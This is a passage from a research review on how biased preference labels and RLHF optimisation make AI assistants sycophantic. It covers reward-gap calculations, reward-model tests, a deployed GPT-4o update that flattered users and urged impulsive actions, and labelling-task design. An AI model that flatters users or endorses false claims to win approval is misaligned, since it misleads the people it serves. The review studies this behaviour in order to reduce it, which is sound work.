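where *β* is the strength of optimisation. A weaker penalty for drifting means a larger *β*. If all agreeing answers earn one reward and all corrections earn another, the odds of agreement change by a simple rule:

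new odds = old odds × exp(*β* × reward gap)

A small gap can therefore have a large effect, because *β* multiplies it before the exponential is taken.

If labellers favour one view and users are evenly split on it, the bias cancels out in the overall win rate for agreement. Suppose half the users in a dataset say that searing seals in juices and half say that it doesn't. If labellers like the searing theory, and answers endorsing it win 58 per cent of the time, then agreement wins 58 per cent of the time with the first group and 42 per cent with the second, which averages to 50 per cent.

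If labellers favour whatever the user said, the agreeing answer wins 58 per cent of the time, both when the user supports the theory and when the user rejects it. The theory then wins 58 per cent of comparisons on prompts from its supporters and 42 per cent on prompts from its opponents, so a count of wins for each side would look balanced. But a reward model scores an answer together with its prompt, so it can learn to reward agreement with either side. Collecting prompts from both sides of a debate therefore doesn't remove this bias.

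### A worked example

Suppose an assistant agrees with false claims 30 per cent of the time before preference training. The reward gap in this example is the log-odds that a wrongly agreeing answer wins, calculated from the ratio of wins to losses for such answers in the audit by Bhattacharjee and colleagues.

| Dataset | Wins and losses (% of all pairs) | Log-odds | Agreement at *β* = 1 | Agreement at *β* = 5 | Agreement at *β* = 10 |
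|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 8.8 and 6.4 | 0.32 | 37% | 68% | 91% |
| Chatbot Arena | 10.9 and 8.8 | 0.21 | 35% | 56% | 78% |
| Community Alignment | 6.6 and 6.5 | 0.015 | 30% | 32% | 33% |

For HH-RLHF at a strength of 5, the starting odds of agreeing with a false claim are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying them by exp(5 × 0.32), about 4.9, raises them to 2.1, a probability of 68 per cent. The assistant would go from usually correcting false claims to usually agreeing with them, even though labellers chose wrongful agreement only slightly more often than the alternative.

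These results are illustrations rather than forecasts, because they depend heavily on the strengths, which don't come from any real training run. The calculation also pools all prompts, so it treats claims about steak and medicine alike, even though labellers may be biased on only one of them. It assumes that all agreeing answers earn one reward and all corrections earn another, and that the two kinds of answer don't differ in anything else labellers care about, such as clarity.

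If developers instead keep the highest-scoring of several answers, only the ranking matters. If every agreeing answer scored even slightly higher than every correction, picking the best of five would produce agreement unless all five were corrections, which would raise agreement from 30 to 83 per cent for any of the three datasets. In practice, scores vary within each group, so a tiny gap between the groups' average scores changes few rankings.

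### When the effect fails

The bias has little effect on questions that the assistant almost always answers correctly. If it would agree with the cook once in a thousand times, the HH-RLHF gap at a strength of 5 would raise that to about five times in a thousand. The same gap has a much larger effect on questions where the assistant's answers already vary.

Agreeing answers can also win most comparisons without earning a higher average reward. Suppose 90 per cent of agreeing answers beat corrections 60 per cent of the time, but the other 10 per cent are so fawning that they win only 1 per cent of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54 per cent of comparisons overall. But the log-odds of winning are 0.41 for the ordinary answers and −4.6 for the fawning ones, which average to −0.09, so corrections earn the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen even when agreeing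 answers win nearly every comparison.

The average reward predicts the direction of change only under weak optimisation. Under strong optimisation, the direction depends on the average of exp(*β* × reward) in each group, which is dominated by the highest rewards. At an optimisation strength of 5, the assistant in this example would stop writing fawning answers and write more of the ordinary agreeing ones, and agreement would rise from 30 to about 75 per cent.

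The outcome reverses if the lopsided comparisons come from excellent corrections. Suppose agreeing answers are all alike. They beat nine in ten corrections 60 per cent of the time, but lose to the tenth 99 per cent of the time. Agreement again wins 54 per cent of comparisons, yet at a strength of 5 the assistant would almost always write the excellent correction. Labellers who strongly prefer a few excellent corrections therefore protect better against sycophancy than labellers who strongly reject a few very bad agreeing answers.

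### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty that stops optimisation from increasing sycophancy while changing the result of ordinary training as little as possible. The developer subtracts it from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false claim. In the simplified example, the penalty equals the reward gap, so subtracting 0.32 would keep the HH-RLHF assistant's rate of agreement at its starting level of 30 per cent.

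This leaves in place any sycophancy that the assistant had before preference training. The developer also needs to know which claims are false and which answers agree with them. If an automatic detector identifies those answers, optimisation may exploit its errors. For instance, an answer might endorse a claim through selective framing without saying that the user is right. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy when a program picked the best of several answers.

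### Testing the link from reward to behaviour

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions with a planted error. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer but admitted being unsure. In others, the user challenged the assistant's first answer by asking "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. The researchers scored the answers with public reward models trained on human preferences.

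The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, but agreeing answers earned a higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of them, often enough to matter. The share was similar for three reward models of very different sizes, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

Style may explain part of the bias. The researchers used different instructions to produce the two sets of answers and did not control for length or tone, so the agreeing answers may have sounded more encouraging or assertive. Some prompts also contained no error to correct. One asked for the assistant's favourite colour, and in one of the listed templates the user suggested the right answer.

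The researchers next tested whether the tilt predicted behaviour. They took ordinary answers from a different model and used the reward model to select the best from increasingly large batches. Larger batches led to more agreement on prompts where the reward had favoured agreement, and to less on the others. This matches the theory and shows that a tilt measured on specially written answers carries over to ordinary ones. A model that had gone through reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from. But the researchers didn't measure bias in the labels used to train the reward models, so they didn't test whether biased labels cause the tilt.

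### Training with AI judges

Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, for 1,000 steps, using an AI judge to score its answers against written criteria that emphasised a value such as supportiveness, empathy or social harmony. For comparison, they trained other copies with criteria that emphasised the opposite. They did this for 20 values and tested every copy on about 3,300 messages containing claims that didn't deserve simple agreement.

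| Training step | Extra inappropriate agreement when the criteria emphasised the value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 percentage points |
| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

By the end of training, the copies trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for those trained to suppress them. A copy trained with neutral criteria did so 37.9 per cent of the time, so about two points of the gap came from emphasising the values and one from suppressing them. Supportiveness produced the largest gap, at six points.

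The growing gap fits the prediction that optimisation amplifies a bias in the reward. It is only indirect evidence about human labels, because the experiment used none. The prompts came from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, but the researchers discarded the labellers' choices. They picked the 20 values because an AI judge that prioritised them tended to prefer sycophantic answers. Some of the judge's criteria nearly required agreement. For social harmony, the judge had to favour answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". When the researchers chose 20 values at random, the gap was positive for some and negative for others.

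Even with criteria this lopsided, the gap was far smaller than the 38-point rise in the worked example. The training may have been weaker than a strength of 5 implies, or the example's simplifications may exaggerate the effect.

### Sycophancy without a preference for agreement

Labels can also make a model more sycophantic without favouring agreement. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released its preference data. They asked the model factual questions that it could answer correctly, then told it that it was wrong or asked whether it was sure. It abandoned its correct answer 12 per cent of the time before preference training and 32 per cent afterwards.

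When only one of two answers in the preference data endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred 10.6 per cent of the time. By Shapira and colleagues' reasoning, a model trained on such data should learn to correct people.

Blank and colleagues trace the rise to the models that wrote the answers. In about half the data, a large model wrote every preferred answer and a much smaller one wrote every rejected answer. The large model was 22.5 times as likely to give way when challenged, and the trained model apparently learned this tendency along with the better writing. When the researchers swapped the labels on that half to make the small model's answers the preferred ones, the trained model gave way only 0.6 per cent of the time. Across 15 models trained with different pairs of writers, the ratio of the two writers' sycophancy rates explained about three-quarters of the variation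 in the result.

These preferences came from AI systems, but human labellers who prefer a stronger model's answers for their quality might pass on its sycophancy in the same way. The result does not refute Shapira and colleagues, because giving way to a challenge differs from endorsing a false premise in a first message. But it does mean that an unbiased set of mixed comparisons cannot guarantee an unbiased assistant.

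How much preference training adds to sycophancy also depends on the test. Yang and colleagues examined the same stage of OLMo 3's training with three other measures of sycophancy and found increases of two to four percentage points, not 20. In all three model families they studied, sycophancy scores before preference training were already at least 92 per cent of their later level. Preference labels may still be partly responsible for those earlier scores, because much of the earlier training material came from AI models that had themselves gone through preference training.

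## Who does the labelling

Training can amplify any bias in the labels, so developers have reason to care who supplies them. They can ask the person who wrote the prompt or someone else to label the responses, and they can select labellers for temperament or knowledge.

### The author-labeller conjecture

Shapira and colleagues base their conjecture about labellers who write their own prompts on self-agreement. If labellers often pick the agreeing answer because they share the user's belief, models trained on labels from the people who wrote the prompts should be more sycophantic, and having somebody else label the answers should reduce the problem.

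How much independent labellers help depends on how common the belief is. Suppose people who think that searing seals in juices pick the answer that agrees with them 80 per cent of the time, and everyone else picks it 20 per cent of the time. The cook believes what she wrote, so she picks it 80 per cent of the time. Independent labellers pick it 50 per cent of the time if half of them share her belief, and 26 per cent of the time if only one in ten does. They therefore help most when the error is rare, and not at all when everybody makes it.

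By the same arithmetic, authors make better labellers than outsiders when the author is right and most people are wrong. A cook who knows that searing meat does not seal in its juices would recognise the correct answer, while outsiders who believe the myth would mark it down. The conjecture concerns only prompts that contain a false belief, but a developer has to choose labellers for prompts with and without one.

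There are psychological reasons to expect more bias from authors than from outsiders, even outsiders who share their beliefs. An author who asks about her own essay has her self-image at stake. She has also committed herself to the claim by putting it in writing, and commitment strengthened people's preference for supporting information in the selective exposure experiments. Jonas and colleagues found that advisers searched more evenly than people choosing for themselves, at least when the advisers only made a recommendation. The author does have a motive to be accurate, because she may have to act on the answer. But practical stakes didn't reliably make people more even-handed in the experiments, so this motive seems unlikely to offset much of the bias.

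The audits of preference datasets can't settle the question, because the datasets differ in many ways besides who labelled them. Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture, and no published experiment seems to have compared authors' and outsiders' labels on the same mixed comparisons. The closest evidence comes from studies of conversation and flattery.

### When users and outsiders rate the same conversation

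Svikhnushina and Pu (2024), in *Online vs Offline*, used conversations between paid workers and four chatbots designed to be empathetic. The workers had role-played an assigned emotional situation for six turns and then rated the chatbot. Svikhnushina and Pu asked three outsiders to read and rate each conversation. The outsiders' scores had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with the workers' scores, compared with 0.58 for GPT-4 when it was given detailed instructions.

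Much of the gap probably comes from noise. The outsiders barely agreed with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.11 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). By a rough calculation, the average of three people who agree that little can't correlate above about 0.5 with anything. Noise matters less when developers pool many labels, and the outsiders' average score for each chatbot closely tracked the users' average. But part of the gap was systematic, because whether the situation was happy or sad affected the users' verdicts and made no detectable difference to the outsiders'.

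In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, the outsiders were told to judge as if they were the users, but their preferences correlated only weakly with the users' own. The correlation was 0.35 for conversations about a factual topic. For conversations about a user's own emotional experience, it was 0.14, which is indistinguishable from zero with 50 conversations.

That study also shows how personal a preference can be. Users liked a chatbot much more if they thought it talked the way they did, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.67 in the two kinds of conversation. Outsiders' ratings of the same similarity were almost unrelated to how much the users liked the chatbot. People may enjoy a way of talking that resembles their own, or they may see a resemblance in any chatbot they already like.

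The studies show that an outsider's label is a poor guide to what a particular user liked. They don't establish that users are more biased than outsiders, because neither study recorded whether the user had said anything false or whether the chatbot had agreed. The mismatch could help or hurt a developer worried about agreement bias, depending on why the user liked the response.

### Being flattered and watching flattery

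Research on flattery between people deals more directly with agreement and praise. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) reviews work showing that recipients tend to accept flattery because it matches their good opinion of themselves, while onlookers look for the flatterer's motive. In the paper's own studies, with a total of 4,612 participants, people who saw a leader reward a flatterer often concluded that the leader was naive.

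*Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings* (Peck and Levashina, 2017) pooled 18 articles on how candidates and employees try to make a good impression. These efforts raised interview ratings more when the interviewer gave the rating than when an observer did. This is the closest parallel to the conjecture, but vanity need not be the cause. Peck and Levashina consider the possibility that interviewers are less able to separate charm from competence because they have to ask questions, listen and judge all at once. The tactics also included boasting, which has no obvious counterpart in an answer that agrees with the cook.

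Onlookers have biases too. In *Observing flattery*, Chan and Sengupta argue that people who see someone else receive a sincere-seeming compliment may react badly at first, because they compare themselves with the person being praised, but approve on reflection. An independent labeller might therefore mark down deserved praise for a stranger's novel.

People who receive a chatbot's agreement may respond to it differently from people who only observe it. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were more willing to use a chatbot again if it had agreed with them. Among the onlookers in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, the correlation between how uncritically a chatbot seemed to agree and how willing they were to use it was 0.01 in one study and 0.07 in the other. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* suggests that recipients notice agreement less because a reply that endorses a sensible view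 just looks appropriate. The paper leaves the difference between recipients and onlookers as an open question, which is right because the two sets of studies used different conversations and measures.

One result counts against a large effect of self-relevance. Participants who imagined being the user in someone else's dispute favoured the agreeing reply at least as much as participants discussing their own conflicts. If imagining is enough to produce the bias, telling independent labellers to put themselves in the user's place may bring back much of the bias that using them was meant to remove.

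### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of user feedback contributing to sycophancy is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

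The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward signal. OpenAI had found such clicks useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the clicks can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's shorter, earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback.

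Before the release, the company's automated tests looked good. A small group of ordinary users also seemed to like the model in a trial that tracked measures such as thumbs clicks, choices between two answers and how much people used it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. The company weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

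Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good, and give more weight to hands-on testing and long-term satisfaction. It also planned to let users opt in to an early trial and give direct feedback.

The expert testers talked to the model themselves, so it was flattering them too, and we can't explain what they noticed by treating them as outsiders. They differed from ordinary users in their experience, their knowledge of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, and their task, which was to look for problems. Any of these differences could explain why they noticed something.

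The training changes don't isolate the effect of self-relevance either, because OpenAI also altered the model's use of memory and added fresher data in the same update. Its early assessment was that each change may have contributed. Memory could have contributed even without biased labels. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user directly before a question, 14 models agreed inappropriately about seven percentage points more often on average. Nobody collected thumbs clicks from outsiders on the same answers, and a reward signal based on outsiders' approval might have favoured agreeable answers just as much.

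### Labellers' temperament and opinions

Developers who have to use authors as labellers, or who find that independent labellers are biased too, might try to select people less prone to favour responses that agree with them. The evidence on most of the obvious traits comes from psychology, and applying it to preference labels is an inference.

Closed-mindedness had one of the largest effects in the selective exposure experiments, though the estimate comes from only a few groups choosing what to read. The experiments suggest that a closed-minded labeller would favour her own view, whether or not the user shares it. An open-minded labeller should do so less in either case, which makes this trait more promising than most for selecting labellers. Asking people directly whether they care about the truth is unlikely to identify the open-minded ones. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey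 in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI, but participants in Naveed and Fain's own study gave the lowest ratings to the assistant that put accuracy first.

Attachment to a topic has firmer support, from experiments on choosing what to read and, less consistently, from experiments on judging arguments. Because a person's attachment varies by topic, a developer could use it to assign work instead of excluding people. A committed vegetarian may judge answers about the ethics of meat poorly but answers about tax well. In the audits of real labels, the preference for agreement was larger on contested moral questions than on contested factual ones, which hints at an effect of attachment. But the audits classified the claims and didn't measure how much any labeller cared about them.

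Labellers' self-esteem doesn't clearly predict whether they will favour flattery. Self-verification research suggests that people with a low opinion of their own writing will often choose criticism of it. An experiment reported by Medical Economics suggests that they might be especially easy to flatter. Fifty-five students received an overly flattering message from a shop that obviously wanted their business, and rated the shop higher afterwards. The effect was stronger in students who had criticised themselves and weaker in those who had practised self-affirmation. Both findings may be right, because the experiment involved temporary self-criticism rather than a settled self-view, and measured how much students liked a shop rather than which feedback they chose.

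Psychology also finds that people rate arguments for their own side more highly, so a political match between labeller and user matters. Suppose labellers choose the agreeing answer 70 per cent of the time when they share a mistaken user's politics, and 40 per cent of the time when they don't. If four-fifths of the labellers belong to one party, they will collectively choose the agreeing answer in 64 per cent of comparisons for mistaken users from that party, and in 46 per cent for mistaken users from the other party. The assistant would learn to agree with mistaken users from the majority party and correct those from the other. With equal numbers of labellers from each party, both figures become 55 per cent, so users from both parties are treated equally but some bias towards agreement remains.

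### Errors that labellers miss

The strongest evidence from labelling itself concerns what labellers know and notice, as the harder misconceptions in the experiment by Sharma and colleagues showed.

Confident writing makes errors harder to see. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did in the same answers, and they were more likely to miss errors when the tone was assertive. A confident falsehood therefore has an advantage over a hedged correction, even if the labeller would welcome the correction.

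An agreeable manner may also affect judgments of accuracy. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had outsiders read transcripts of chatbots that recommend products or films and rate many qualities. The ratings largely reflected a single overall impression, so a separate accuracy score from such a labeller may just repeat that impression.

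Labellers miss some errors because they don't read far enough. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how people read while giving preference labels, found that they tended to skip the later part of answers, especially the ones they went on to reject, and were more likely to reread the answer they chose. They may have stopped reading because they had already decided. Either way, if an answer opens with the searing time and leaves the correction for its last paragraph, labellers may reject it without reading the correction.

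Changing a labeller's motive would do little if the labeller can't tell which answer is true, just as very large rewards did little for the students in Nairobi. Subject knowledge and time to check would help both author-labellers and independent labellers. If a developer gave labellers that knowledge and time and their preference for agreement disappeared, it would be hard to argue that they had mainly wanted confirmation.

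But labellers need expertise in the specific subject of the claim, since general political knowledge didn't protect Taber and Lodge's students from bias. A food scientist who knows why a crust leaks is less likely to misjudge the two steak answers than someone who is just well read.

### What each choice of labeller costs

Outside labellers often don't know what the user needed. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) compared users' satisfaction with outside labellers' ratings, and in about a third of conversations the user's rating matched the minority view among the labellers. When a question is about a recipe or a letter to a landlord, the prompt's author may be the only person who can say whether an answer solved the problem. Replacing every author with an outside labeller would lose that information on the many prompts where agreement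 isn't at issue. It makes more sense to send mixed comparisons to outside labellers and leave the rest with the authors, though someone first has to identify the mixed ones.

Screening labellers by personality would narrow the range of views represented in the labels. The selective exposure researchers measured closed-mindedness partly with questionnaires on authoritarianism, which tend to include items on obedience, tradition and religion. Excluding high scorers would therefore remove more people from some political and religious groups than from others. A model trained on the remaining labellers' choices would reflect their tastes on everything, including matters with no right answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite approach, using representative groups of labellers, which may better capture people's preferences against inappropriate agreement.

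Developers could screen applicants more fairly by testing the behaviour itself. They could mix trial comparisons in which the user is known to be wrong with others in which the user is right. People who choose well on both kinds can tell when agreement is deserved. Trials with only mistaken users would favour applicants who contradict everyone.

Experts cost more than other labellers, and they may also be the most committed to a particular view. A dietitian who has built her reputation on recommending the same regime for twenty years may reward answers that agree with users who follow it, even if it turns out to be useless. Her expertise is safest to rely on when a claim can be checked against something other than professional opinion. On disputed questions, a developer would do better to hire experts who disagree with one another.

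### An experiment to settle the conjecture

A direct test has to separate the effect of writing a prompt from the effect of believing what it says. Researchers could first ask each participant, say, 60 factual questions and have them rate how sure they are of each answer. Most people will hold some true beliefs and some false ones. For a random half of these beliefs, the participant writes a message to an assistant that states the belief and asks a related question. For the other half, they read a message in which someone else states the belief. For each message, they then choose between an answer that agrees with the belief and one that corrects it. The two answers are matched for length, tone and clarity and shown in random order.

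The researchers would randomly choose which beliefs each participant writes about, so authorship wouldn't depend on who holds a belief or how firmly. They couldn't randomly assign whether a belief is true, because participants already hold their false beliefs before the study. They would therefore compare people who wrote about a claim with others who believe it, separately for true and false claims.

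| Explanation | When the shared belief is false | When the shared belief is true |
|---|---|---|
| Only the shared belief matters | Authors and other believers choose agreement equally often | Equally often |
| People want their own message confirmed | Authors choose agreement more often | Authors choose agreement more often |
| Writing the message makes people think harder | Authors choose agreement less often | Authors choose agreement more often |

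The second row might be visible only for false beliefs, because nearly everyone may choose agreement when the belief is true.

Participants should also judge messages that state beliefs they reject. Comparing these choices with their choices on other people's messages that state beliefs they share would measure self-agreement, the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues propose. Their conjecture would hold if people who wrote a message chose wrongful agreement more often than a typical outsider did. Self-agreement alone could produce that result, without any wish for confirmation.

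To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 55 and 60 per cent, the researchers would need about 1,500 labels on false beliefs in each group. In practice they would need more, because one person's choices resemble each other. If participants averaged ten false beliefs in each half, a few hundred people would be enough.

Some participants could also write messages stating claims they don't believe, as paid workers sometimes must, to show whether writing a message matters even when the writer doesn't believe it. Another version could test claims that bear on self-image, using participants' own essays that independent graders have already marked. Outsiders can't hold the same belief about themselves, but the researchers could choose outsiders who had rated the essay as highly as its author did.

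The conjecture also covers trained models, so the last step is to train two reward models on the same prompts and answers, one with the authors' labels and one with labels from randomly chosen outsiders. The researchers would then compare how the two models score answers that agree with false claims absent from the training data.

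## How the labelling task is designed

A labeller may choose differently if the developer changes the question, the information on the screen or what the job pays for. Two laboratories described their instructions in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to put helpfulness first when labelling OpenAI's training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's workers had to reward answers that were both helpful and honest, but largely decided for themselves what "helpful" meant. They often preferred answers with broken web links, though checking a link takes seconds. Both laboratories may have changed their instructions since.

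Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one labeller, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. If a cook says that searing meat seals in its juices, the first labeller would prefer a response that corrects her, while the second may prefer one that agrees. Asking the same labeller again won't reveal this difference, because each may apply their own meaning consistently.

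### Asking about accuracy first

A developer could ask the labeller which steak answer is more accurate before asking which one she prefers. The labeller then looks for errors before she commits to an answer, which is when asking people to be careful seems to work best. She may still prefer the answer that agrees with her, but she will have just judged it less accurate.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* reports the nearest test on real labelling. One group of crowdworkers checked answers for a list of errors and then scored each answer's overall quality, while another group gave only the overall score. Almost every kind of error was more strongly linked to overall scores in the first group. The researchers attribute this to priming, but some of the difference would have appeared even without priming, because the people who marked the errors also gave the first group's scores. Comparing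 both groups' scores with errors found by experts would be fairer.

A long checklist may also distract people from factual accuracy. The group that gave only overall scores rated the model Falcon 40B slightly above MPT 30B (3.79 against 3.76 out of 5). The error-checkers rated MPT higher (3.77 against 3.66), even though they had marked more factual errors in its answers (5.6 per cent against 4.2). MPT did better on most of the other items, such as relevance and formatting. These differences may be chance, but a single question about accuracy seems safer than a list of ten possible faults. The researchers also paid more to have a pair of answers checked for errors (£0.60) than to have it scored (£0.30), which suggests that checking took about twice as long.

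Rewording the question may not be enough to make labellers apply the intended criterion. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), people compared two routes for a vehicle in a simple computer game. Some were asked "Which path do you prefer?", and others were asked about either immediate outcomes or good decision-making. With nine people per wording, the question about outcomes shifted choices slightly towards that criterion, and the question about decision-making had no statistically significant effect. In a follow-up, a question aimed at one criterion shifted choices reliably only towards a different one.

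Training people to apply a criterion, with a worked example and feedback on practice choices, had a clearer effect. But only the simpler of the two criteria carried over when people moved to a new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the harder one had tired people out. Comparing routes differs a lot from comparing chatbot answers, but the results suggest that a short rule labellers practise works better than a carefully worded question they read once.

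The order and layout of questions also affect the labels people give. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which the share of tweets labelled offensive ranged from 33.8 to 40.0 per cent, depending on how the researchers arranged two questions. The experiment didn't show which order gives better labels. There is a reasonable case for asking about accuracy first, but the evidence comes mostly from psychology and one indirect test.

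### Separate verdicts on accuracy and tone

If labellers score accuracy and tone separately, they can reward an answer for being kind without also having to call it right. But people find it hard to keep the two apart. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, researchers told crowdworkers to judge each kind of error separately, and included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but no more likely to be false, yet the crowdworkers marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory. Since irrelevance can lower an accuracy score, a pleasant tone can probably raise one.

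Scoring answers separately may also be less sensitive to differences in quality than simply choosing between them. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model answer 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. For some tasks, 51 lawyers chose the better of two answers, and for others they scored each answer against a checklist written by legal experts. The lawyers' choices favoured the answer intended to be better 66.9 per cent of the time, and their checklist scores did so 54.2 per cent of the time, where chance would be 50. Choosing typically took 1.9 minutes and scoring 4.7.

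Much of that advantage may have come from length, because the better answers were usually longer. After testing 300 more pairs with the lengths reversed, Yang and colleagues estimated that length accounted for about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference for the best answers. If the same share applied to all the choices, their lead over chance would shrink from 17 points to about 6, close to the checklist's 4. The checklist scores may also partly reflect length, so this doesn't show that the two methods are equally good. But it does suggest that choosing was so fast partly because the lawyers relied on an easy cue.

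*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that labellers consistently preferred one of two answers in 45.5 per cent of cases where both had the same helpfulness score. Choices therefore reveal differences that ratings miss, possibly including how much each answer agrees with the user. In the feedback experiments, too, people's choices and ratings didn't always favour the same motive.

A compromise is to ask labellers which answer is more accurate, then which has the better tone, and finally which they prefer overall. This keeps the task comparative and shows the developer when a labeller preferred the answer they judged less accurate. The separate choices are worth collecting to diagnose the bias, but there is much less reason to expect them to remove it by themselves.

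Labellers also need a way to say that they can't tell. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey answers change sharply when people can reply "I don't know", and paying people for that reply reduced partisan answers to factual questions. A labeller who has to guess may favour the more agreeable answer. The developer loses some labels by offering the option, and has to stop labellers from using it to skip difficult work.

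### Sources and reference answers

Reference material should help labellers who don't know the truth or who share the user's mistake. The misconception test by Sharma and colleagues can't show how much it would help, because none of the workers could look things up.

Telling labellers to look facts up is evidently not enough to make them catch errors. The error-checkers in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* were told to use Wikipedia or Google, but they marked only 4.3 per cent of ordinary answers as factually wrong. The researchers checked a smaller sample and found errors in 20.3 per cent. Labellers probably skip the search, and putting the relevant passage next to the two answers would make the search unnecessary.

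A reference answer is quicker to use than a source but riskier. In the same research, crowdworkers marked 8.3 per cent of the datasets' own reference texts as factually wrong, a higher rate than for the outputs of any of the four models. If labellers trust a mistaken reference, they will all make the same error, and their agreement will make the label look reliable. A short extract from a good source lets them notice when a claim doesn't match the source. Someone still has to find the extract, so the method is better suited to factual claims that many users make than to one person's novel or quarrel. For such claims, providing an extract is one of the more promising changes because it directly addresses ignorance and shared error.

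### Hiding the user's view

An independent labeller can't favour agreement with an opinion she hasn't seen. The developer could remove the cook's theory from her message and leave only the question about searing time, or replace the theory with "Some people say that searing seals in juices." In Celniker's experiments, people judged a study's methods with less bias before they knew its result, which supports this approach.

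However, the answers may also reveal the user's view. "You're right that searing locks in moisture" shows what the cook thinks, so the developer would have to edit the answers too. Editing also removes details that a good answer should respond to, such as the user's worry or level of knowledge. And hiding the cook's belief doesn't help a labeller who shares it, or an author-labeller, who knows what she wrote.

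The developer could instead hide the user's view only while labellers judge accuracy, then reveal it before they make their overall choice. The reward model should still train on the original message, or it won't learn how to answer people who state a view. As a further check, the developer can reverse the user's view in the prompt. Labellers are following the user if they prefer "searing seals in juices" when the user believes it and "searing doesn't seal in juices" when the user doubts it. The psychological case for hiding the view is fairly strong, but it applies only where the developer can remove the view without changing the question.

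### Paying for accuracy and making the answer matter

Developers often measure labellers by how much they agree with one another. Ouyang and colleagues report that their training labellers agreed about 73 per cent of the time. Agreement is a useful sign of care, but it is a poor basis for pay. If developers pay for agreement and seven in ten labellers believe that searing meat seals in its juices, a labeller who knows this is false will earn more by choosing the wrong answer.

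Paying for accuracy avoids this, and it reduced partisan bias in experiments on factual questions and headlines. A developer could hide comparisons with known answers among the ordinary ones and pay workers a bonus for getting them right. Sharma and colleagues calculated how often each worker chose the truthful answer over the sycophantic one, so this can be measured, but they didn't test whether rewarding truthful choices would change what workers chose.

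Passing an ordinary attention check doesn't mean a labeller will notice factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, crowdworkers gave the lower score to an answer meant for a different prompt more than 97 per cent of the time, but people recruited in much the same way for the second experiment missed most of the factual errors.

How a developer pays labellers can also encourage haste. Anthropic found it easier to reward high-quality conversations on Upwork, where it could pay by the hour, than on Mechanical Turk, where it paid by the task. The Mechanical Turk workers were much faster and produced about 80 per cent of the data.

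Besides paying a bonus, a developer could give labellers a task that a false answer would make harder. After reading the two steak answers, a labeller might have to explain to a new cook why a seared steak can still be dry. In the selective exposure experiments, people chose opposing material more readily when they needed it for a debate, but a general sense that the issue mattered didn't reliably help. The task must depend on the truth, because asking the labeller to write something the cook would enjoy would make the agreeing answer more useful. This is the most speculative of the changes because the evidence comes from people choosing what to read. The extra work would also cost more than a second question, so it makes most sense for a small set of important comparisons.

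### Stress and working conditions

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that working conditions can bias labels even if the instructions are good. Some people who label harmful content work at high volume, see disturbing material repeatedly and receive little support. The hypothesis is that labellers under such strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. This preference would coincide with agreement bias when a distressed user wants comfort but also needs correcting.

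The proposal includes a calculation but no data. Suppose a fifth of labels come from people under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. That answer's overall win rate then rises by three points (0.2 × 15), for example from 50 to 53 per cent. Collecting more labels under the same conditions won't remove the shift, because strain moves these labellers' choices in the same direction.

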